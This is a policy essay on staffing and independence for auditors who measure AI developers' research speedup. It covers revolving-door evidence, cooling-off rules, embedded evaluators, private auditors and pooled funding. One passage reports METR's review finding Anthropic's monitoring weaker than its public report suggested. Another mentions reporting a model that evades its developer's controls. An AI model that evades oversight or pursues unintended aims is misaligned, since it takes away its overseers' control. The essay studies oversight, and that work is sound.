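Skill and favouritism can go together among credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Elisabeth Kempf found a bias of roughly the same size among analysts of riskier corporate debt, but also that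 this group was more accurate overall.

A newer study, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), looks at officials who are still in government. Federal law restricts what former staff may do for a year after they leave if their basic pay exceeded a certain threshold. The study found, in payroll data on 23 million federal employees, that 13 agencies had unusually many people earning just below that threshold. It estimates that about a third of the relevant staff at those agencies gave up an average of $7,000 a year to stay below it, for instance by turning down promotions.

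These agencies also issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less to comply with, which fits leniency better than toughness. But the agencies differ from the rest of government in other ways, so the payroll data are good evidence that officials care about future jobs and weaker evidence that this makes them lenient. No failed replication of these studies seems to have appeared, although most of the findings rest on one study of one profession.

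### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what future employers want. A patent law firm wants examiners to approve its applications, but a firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing when an SEC lawyer defeats another firm's client. It can later offer that lawyer's experience to its own clients. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues that the revolving door's effect varies by agency.

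Junior examiners also get less scrutiny than SEC lawyers in civil cases. A supervisor has to sign off a junior examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality, because supervisors are busy and rejections slow their unit down. An SEC lawyer in a civil case has an opponent, a judge and sometimes reporters watching.

Only some of the studies can detect favouritism toward a particular company. The patent and credit-rating studies compare decisions about a future employer with decisions about others, and both find favouritism. The SEC and banking studies mostly measure whether people who leave, or agencies that many people leave, are tough in general. Both sets of results could be correct, because an official could be strict with everyone except one future employer.

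### Which of these cases does a speedup audit resemble?

A speedup audit resembles patent examination more than the SEC's court cases, because the company under audit is a possible employer with a direct interest in the result. An evaluator who wants to return to frontier research has only about five companies to choose from, and would spend most of their time in government auditing them. The patent examiners' generosity extended to firms that might have hired them, which for an evaluator could mean nearly every company they audit.

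Outsiders would also struggle to notice a small favour. An evaluator could choose a slightly lower exponent on labour, which in the earlier calculation was enough to keep Anthropic below its threshold. Either exponent would be defensible, and the records that might show which is better would probably be confidential.

The larger pay gap makes the incentive much stronger for AI evaluators than for patent examiners. Suppose that pleasing a company raises someone's chance of a job there by five percentage points, and that they would keep the job for three years. For a patent examiner who could go from $104,000 a year to $160,000 as a patent attorney, that is worth 0.05 × 3 × $56,000 = $8,400. For an evaluator who could earn $300,000 more a year at a developer, it is worth $45,000. But if developers preferred to hire tough evaluators, the $45,000 would be an incentive to be tough, so the pay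 gap affects the strength of the incentive more than its direction.

The best argument for expecting evaluators to be tough is that developers hire researchers mainly for technical skill, the condition under which Che's model is favourable. A sensible research manager should be impressed by someone who found a mistake in the company's own analysis. But confidentiality weakens this argument. An SEC lawyer wins cases in public, whereas the only potential employer who sees an evaluator's best work may be the developer it embarrassed.

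Evaluators also can't always tell which finding a developer would prefer, so one who wanted to please the company would probably stay close to the company's published estimate. Several people share an audit, so each has less control over the result than a patent examiner has over an application.

The most likely effect is therefore that evaluators who may later work for a developer lean modestly towards its position on questions of judgement. This is an inference from other fields. Direct evidence will be slow to accumulate, because a government that carried out ten audits a year would need 28 years to collect as many cases as the SEC study had.

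### Who has moved from government to a developer

The people confirmed to have moved to developers were leaders, advisers and policy officials, and none is known to have tested models. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in February 2024. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left on 5 February 2025, shortly after the change of president. Concordia's undated biography *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. Nothing in the public record suggests that a future job influenced the agreements.

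Matt Clifford joined the advisory board of what is now UK AISI in November 2023, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. He was still a member in February 2025. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk science. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards.

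Five days after he joined Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that Clifford presented this as his own decision, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. MPs have asked to see the department's assessments. The case was about holding two jobs at once, not leniency in an audit, but it shows that an approved arrangement can quickly lose political support.

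DSIT published advice on ten senior officials' new jobs between January 2025 and March 2026. Two of the ten went to Anthropic. DSIT records that Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and joined the company's external affairs team on 18 March. James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined its technical staff the next day. Neither job title indicates that they worked in UK AISI. DSIT (2026) published four officials' moves for the first quarter of 2026, and none was to a frontier developer.

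Two out of ten doesn't reliably show how often evaluators leave for developers. DSIT publishes these details only for two senior grades and for special advisers at an equivalent level, so most of UK AISI's researchers could join a developer without appearing in the record. Neither institute seems to publish its own count.

### What the rules allow

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it restricts | Duration |
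| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US section 207, personal work | All federal officials | Representing others to the government on a specific matter they worked on | Permanent |
| US section 207, supervised work | Officials responsible for a matter in their last year | Representing others to the government on that matter | Two years |
| US section 207, senior staff | Officials above a pay threshold | Contacting their former agency on official business for others | One year |
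| US bank examiner rule | Senior examiners of a particular bank | Any paid work for that bank | One year |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Civil servants, with stricter checks on senior ones | Depends on the case | Up to two years |
| EU Staff Regulations | EU staff | Jobs that conflict with the institution's interests | Two years |

The main American law on such moves, section 207 of the federal criminal code, limits what former officials may say to the government on behalf of a new employer, but generally doesn't stop them from taking the job. Under this law, an evaluator could finish an audit of OpenAI on Friday and start work there on Monday, but could never represent the company to the government about that audit.

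Evaluators barred from appearing before their former agency could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the Washington watchdog POGO, makes this point about Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement. He could not appear before the agency for a year but could help his new firm's clients prepare. The restriction would matter even less to a researcher, who may never need to speak to an official.

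The one-year rule for senior staff wouldn't cover most evaluators either. Its pay threshold was about $197,000 in 2026, almost exactly the top of CAISSI's advertised range, and extra pay for living in an expensive area doesn't count towards it. But an evaluator paid by NIST at the vice president's rate would be well above the threshold. Frontier specialists who receive the special pay meant to attract them could therefore face a restriction that their colleagues don't.

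American ethics rules require officials to recuse themselves from matters involving a company once they begin seeking a job there, but the rules don't cover an evaluator who only hopes to apply next year.

A senior bank examiner who has had broad, continuing responsibility for a bank for at least two months in their last year of service may not accept pay from that bank, even as a consultant, for a year after leaving. A three-month speedup audit would meet the two-month minimum, but the law covers only financial institutions.

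The British government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, now advises on the most senior officials' new jobs, while departments decide most other cases. In *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), for example, the Commission considered a former chief digital officer's part-time role with an AI trade body. He took up the role the following month, subject to conditions.

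The conditions vary a good deal. DSIT told McGregor not to deal with the British government for three months and not to lobby it specifically for Anthropic's benefit for a year. She could still work on an agreement between the government and the company. Lowe had no waiting period and no specific ban on lobbying, though he could not use privileged information from his government work. Those terms may have been reasonable for an engineer, but they would do little to discourage an evaluator from being lenient.

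EU staff must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials are also, in principle, banned from lobbying their former colleagues for 12 months. The AI Office could therefore stop an evaluator from joining a developer they had audited, but it would have to decide case by case.

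### What a longer cooling-off period would cost

Barring evaluators from joining any frontier developer for a year after they leave government would reduce the temptation to please one, but it would also discourage good candidates. In the earlier example, a researcher who joined CAISSI for two years gave up about $606,000. Another year without a $500,000 job would bring the loss to about $1.1 million, less whatever they earned elsewhere that year. They would also return to frontier research after three years away instead of two, and their skills might be badly out of date by then.

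Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated how changing the existing American restriction on senior staff would affect leniency and recruitment. Doubling it to two years would reduce leniency by 2.7% and modestly reduce the number of people willing to work for the government. Removing it would increase leniency by 3% and recruitment by only 0.1%. These estimates may not apply to stricter rules, because the existing restriction mainly limits contact with a former agency. A ban on taking the job at all would be a far greater burden on a researcher with a narrow specialism and five possible employers.

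Agencies already struggle to keep their most qualified staff. Among the bank regulators studied, the median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter rules could make retention worse unless governments change other parts of the job. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people.

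A narrower ban would cover only the developers an evaluator had audited, as the bank rule does. This would help little if every evaluator audited all five companies in turn. But if each audited only two, they could still join the other three without delay, and would have less reason to please the two they audited. However, the ban would steer evaluators towards rivals of the companies whose secrets they had just seen, and a promise of confidentiality would reassure those companies little more than it would with secondees.

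De Chiara and Schwarz suggest making the restriction depend on the regulator's report, which they find is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. An agency might let an evaluator join a company quickly after a critical report but not after a favourable one. This would be hard to apply to a speedup audit, because it may be unclear which result the company prefers. The agency could instead shorten the wait if a second evaluator had independently reached a similar estimate.

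Paid leave would make a one-year ban easier to accept. If a team has four frontier specialists and each stays for two years, two leave each year. Paying both of them CAISI's top salary for a year would cost about $394,000, roughly 4% of the centre's $10 million budget. Each would still earn about $300,000 less than at a developer, so some candidates would turn down a job that came with the ban.

Second reviewers might provide much of the same protection for less money, without making anyone delay their next job. A reviewer would examine the main evidence, write down an estimate before seeing the team's, and check which records the team had decided not to request. If each review took one person-month and the government ran ten audits a year, it would need about 1.4 more staff, assuming they spend 60% of their time on audits. At CAISI's top salary, that would cost about $275,000 a year.

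The reviewer should have no plans to join a developer, or both estimates might be biased in the same direction. Such a reviewer is hard to find for the exponents, because the frontier specialists who can review them are likely to want a developer job too. A government could offer one or two of these specialists paid leave if they agree to wait a year before joining a developer, and let the rest of the team move whenever they like.

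## Who should employ the evaluators?

Evaluators employed by a government have the strongest right to see a developer's records and the least reason to please the developer, but private organisations can recruit scarce specialists sooner. A reasonable compromise would be for private auditors to do much of the work, while the government chooses them and pays them with money it collects from developers. The government would still need a few officials who understand the work well enough to reject a bad audit.

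| Employer | Supply of skilled people | Independence | Access to internal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government, with staff inside the company | Held back by public pay and hiring rules | No client to please, but exposed to political pressure and daily contact with the company | Continuous, with legal backing |
| Licensed private auditor | Free to pay market rates, but recruits from the same small group | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on a contract unless the law requires more |
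| Industry-funded standards body | Can pay well out of members' fees | Members may influence its budget and rules | Could be a condition of membership |

### Government staff inside the company

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives want to station government staff inside AI companies. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

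As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, embedded evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The earlier test would cover models that were already speeding up research inside the company. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require developers to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could demand a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

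A growth limit would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. Suppose the centre set the limit at 1.5 times the earlier pace. METR's main figure for Anthropic, 1.9x, would put the company over the limit, but the 1.4x that METR got by including other companies' models would put it under. The centre would have to choose a method before announcing the limit, or each company would argue for the method that suited it.

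The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their old pace, they would improve as much in that time as they used to in about three years.

METR has six employees inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). As a rough guide, placing six evaluators at each of five developers would require 30 people, compared with 17 in the earlier estimate for two audits a year. Paying all 30 at the top of the American centre's advertised range would cost about $5.9 million a year, more than half of its budget. Some of them would assess the risks of biological weapons or cyberattacks instead of research productivity, so 30 might not be enough.

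In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei also calls these people embedded evaluators, but his example is METR, a nonprofit, rather than a government agency.

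*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes such evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limits might include a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

An evaluator on site could enforce the 60-day wait much better than a visiting team. If a government audits a developer for three months twice a year, nobody is there for the other six months, and the wait could begin and end between visits. An embedded evaluator could check the usage records in the week a new model finished training. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the model was "much stronger", and whether a researcher who asked it to repair a script was using it to build its successor.

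### Resident examiners at banks and nuclear plants

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, and American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The results have been mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed people at the New York Fed and found that supervisors deferred to the institutions they supervised, partly because they relied on bankers' goodwill for information. Staff who disagreed with their superiors tended to keep quiet. One interviewee said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

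An evaluator in a developer's office would be under much the same pressure, because they would have a reason not to embarrass the researchers whose help they need with the chip records. Six outsiders among several thousand employees would probably also pick up some of the company's assumptions, such as which benchmark is the fairest.

Beim's recommendations included hiring experts who were willing to speak up, but that may not be enough. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011, assigned her to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said she was dismissed because she refused to change a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding what had happened.

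Large numbers of examiners don't guarantee effective oversight either. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none in the investment unit whose trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. An AI developer could similarly host evaluators on its safety team while leaving the group that allocates chips unobserved. The evaluators should therefore choose where they sit and which meetings they attend.

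Nuclear inspection offers a partial remedy for deference. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site, and has long limited each to seven years at one plant. Inspectors can walk around the plant without an escort, and they report to the commission's regional office.

But rotation doesn't make an inspector an expert. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that inspectors had known about acid deposits but not recognised how serious they were. Similarly, an evaluator without the right expertise could see a developer's chip records every day and not recognise what is odd about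 them.

A seven-year posting would be far too long at an AI company, since Anthropic did not exist seven years ago. Two years might be about right. If newcomers need three months to learn a company's records, that takes up an eighth of a two-year posting but a quarter of a one-year posting. The government could replace half of each team every year, so that someone always knows the records. It could also have colleagues at headquarters review the team's main judgements, because they don't socialize with the company's staff.

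### Licensed private auditors

Like SAFE, the two other main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so an auditor's opinion could hold up a product even if nobody thought an emergency order necessary. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

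Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence") has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies had already promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A developer that began looking when Transformer reported the deadline on 4 December had less than four weeks, so most will probably choose an organisation that already does such work. Because the requirement is for safety auditors, developers could comply without letting anyone examine research productivity.

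Anthropic already has several independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

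That standard is sensible but hard to apply. For example, Accenture and Anthropic set up a business group in 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture is big enough to survive losing any one partner, but its managers presumably want to keep Anthropic.

The argument for private auditors is that they can pay more and move faster. The $250,600 limit on federal pay doesn't apply to them. A firm that paid four frontier specialists $500,000 each would spend $2 million a year, which the developers could easily afford between them. It could also hire within weeks and keep its staff when a new president took office. METR worked on its productivity assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the result a week later, while the American government's centre had no permanent director.

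However, higher pay doesn't quickly increase the number of people who have run large experiments. If private firms hire the four to eight specialists whom a government audit team needs, the government must find others or do without. Under licensing, every developer would also want an auditor at the same time. Over several years, good salaries might persuade more researchers to make a career of auditing, but the bills would require auditors well before then.

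Private auditors may not be quicker overall than government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that assumes private assessors will do the work, although someone would first have to organise them from scratch. It suggests that a government could do the assessments faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier developers.

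The small number of developers also makes auditors dependent on their clients. A firm with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would only partly address this dependence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A developer could still pay in full for a critical report and hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

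Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department, within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, about imminent risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Faster research isn't on the list, so an auditor who found that a company had tripled its pace of research would have no duty under that provision to tell the government.

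Evaluators need to see more than the finished model, whoever employs them. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of the final version come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it tests models for a living and has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. But the argument is at least as strong for evaluating AI's effect on research productivity.

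### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR has shown how much skilled outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. Its best example, which concerns safety rather than productivity, is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

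METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This makes the conclusion much less reassuring, since those capabilities keep growing. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public version could not have discovered.

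METR could not conclude with much confidence that the risk was low, because it doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This limit was partly scientific, and a government evaluator using the same methods would have faced it too.

EconoTimes reports that METR's six employees at Anthropic now have company equipment, desks and internal tools. But Lorica notes that during the productivity assessment, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, though METR could tell readers that something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

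METR has had some influence without legal powers. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. A company that cares about its reputation may respond to published criticism as readily as to an official order, but other companies can ignore it.

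SE Gyges (2026) criticises this arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

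According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the productivity assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, which it mostly used for data analysis. Its reviews have also been critical enough that simple favouritism is unlikely to explain its conclusions. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a company could face a penalty for turning away a government inspector with a legal right of entry. A law could give private auditors the same right, but without one they have access only as long as the developer allows it.

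### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Delegation can go badly wrong when a regulator stops understanding the work it has handed over, as happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers certify parts of aircraft on its behalf. It once appointed many of these engineers individually, but from 2009 Boeing ran an authorised unit, chose most of its members and managed them. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them.

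Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after false readings from a sensor. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

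Private AI auditors wouldn't be employees of the company they audit, so they would be in a better position than Boeing's engineers were. A researcher on loan from a developer would be closer to the Boeing case. But the FAA's lack of knowledge is a warning for any government that relies on outsiders. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about how the MCAS software worked to properly assess what Boeing was certifying. Boeing had expanded the software's role during development, and too few officials knew enough to ask about the change.

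A developer could just as quietly change how it measures its speedup. If Anthropic altered its version of the capability index between two audits, an official who had never worked with the index might see only that the number had gone down.

Congress tightened the aviation rules in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA had far too few engineers to do all the work itself.

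### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mainly by fees from its members. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or ban violators. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

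Such a body could pay more than a government and offer a longer career than a small audit firm. If membership were compulsory, it could be conditional on access to records, so a developer couldn't dismiss the evaluators after an unwelcome finding. A single permanent staff would also get to know the records of all five companies, and could require the companies to measure staff time and chip use in the same way.

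A body outside government might also have a better claim to neutrality when the government is in a dispute with a developer. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) reports that in June federal officials ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger, and no neutral arbiter could settle the dispute.

The nuclear industry offers an encouraging example of peer inspection. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. The operators took it seriously because an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. Frontier AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but they guard their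 methods from each other far more closely than power companies do, so peer inspection would raise the same objections as borrowing researchers from a rival.

The most serious objection to copying FINRA is that an equivalent body for AI would have too few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none of them can do much damage by complaining about its fees. A body with five developers as members would get a fifth of its money from each, on average. If two of them threatened to lobby for its abolition, its managers would have to listen. The members might also write rules that suited large incumbents, such as record-keeping requirements that no newcomer could afford.

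An industry body might also define its job too narrowly. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had years earlier received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraudulent certificates of deposit, but had doubted that they had authority over the certificates. A body set up to write safety standards could similarly decide that research productivity was a commercial matter, particularly if its members preferred that.

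Even if an industry body employed the evaluators, the government would still need experts of its own. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, a private body that regulates brokerages, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion without that review was probably unconstitutional. Likewise, if a private AI standards body in the United States wanted to bar a developer from training a model, government officials would probably have to review the evidence first, and they would need enough expertise to understand it.

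### Accreditation and pooled payment

A government could keep the advantages of private auditors and make them less dependent on their clients by collecting the fees itself. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and the government would choose the audit firm, so no developer could lower its bill or improve its result by finding a friendlier one. Suppose an auditor costs $750,000 a year including overheads, and an audit takes 12 person-months. Ten audits a year would cost $7.5 million, or $1.5 million for each of five developers. The total is three-quarters of the American centre's annual budget, but each developer's share is a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models.

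The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

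Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle pollution, but 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. A second team can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, but evaluators have no direct way to check an estimate of the exponent on labour. Paying auditors from a central fund would probably do more to stop them from ignoring missing records or accepting a bad survey than to improve their judgement of what caused a speedup.

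Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified firms. If only three could audit a frontier developer, and a former Anthropic manager ran one of them, the government would have two choices for Anthropic. It could still rotate the firms so that none expected to keep the same developer for more than two years.

The government would also have to decide who qualifies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Accreditation based only on degrees and financial independence could admit firms that have good statisticians but nobody who has run a large experiment, while requiring several recent insiders in every firm might exclude every organisation.

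The government would learn more about applicants from a practical test than from a list of qualifications. An applicant could audit an invented company whose records included a selective survey and left out a set of failed experiments and a purchase of chips. The government would count how many of these problems the applicant found. It could repeat the test every year with new records, because an auditor's knowledge goes out of date. It would need somebody who could write convincing records, which is another job for former insiders or for secondees who never see a real company's data.

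Shared accreditation would also save work if American states introduced their own rules, since SAFE, FRONTIER and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place. The Massachusetts Senate has approved a measure that would require outside evaluators to check the strongest models for catastrophic dangers. It is part of a larger bill that the Senate and House have been negotiating since July, and it will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If several states passed such laws and each accredited its own auditors, the same few specialists would have to apply repeatedly and perhaps write a separate report for each state.

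### What officials would still have to understand

A government that buys audits must know what to ask for. "Is the company's research faster?" is too vague. An official would have to specify whether to measure output per researcher or the pace of model improvement, which baseline period to use, and whether gains from additional chips count as an effect of AI.

Officials would also have to read the finished audit critically. They wouldn't need to repeat every calculation, but they should be able to change the exponent on labour and check whether the conclusion still holds. They should know which records such an audit normally uses, so that they notice when one is missing. They should also see the unredacted evidence, because with only the public version they can do little more than trust the auditor.

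Government officials may also have to defend an evaluation's result. The July version of FRONTIER, since revised, would have let a developer challenge an emergency order at a fast hearing, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Commerce Secretary would have had to justify the order there against a company with excellent researchers and lawyers. An official who could only repeat an auditor's estimate would struggle to answer questions about how the auditor had reached it.

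Overseeing audits takes fewer people than doing them, but it requires much the same range of skills. Suppose officials spend three person-months on each audit they oversee, setting the question, attending the most important interviews and rechecking part of the analysis. They also carry out one of the ten audits each year themselves, at 12 person-months, to keep their skills up to date. If 60% of their time goes to this work, the government needs (9 × 3 + 12) / 12 / 0.6 ≈ 5.4 people, about a third of the 17 it would need to do every audit itself. At least one or two of these officials should have run large experiments recently.
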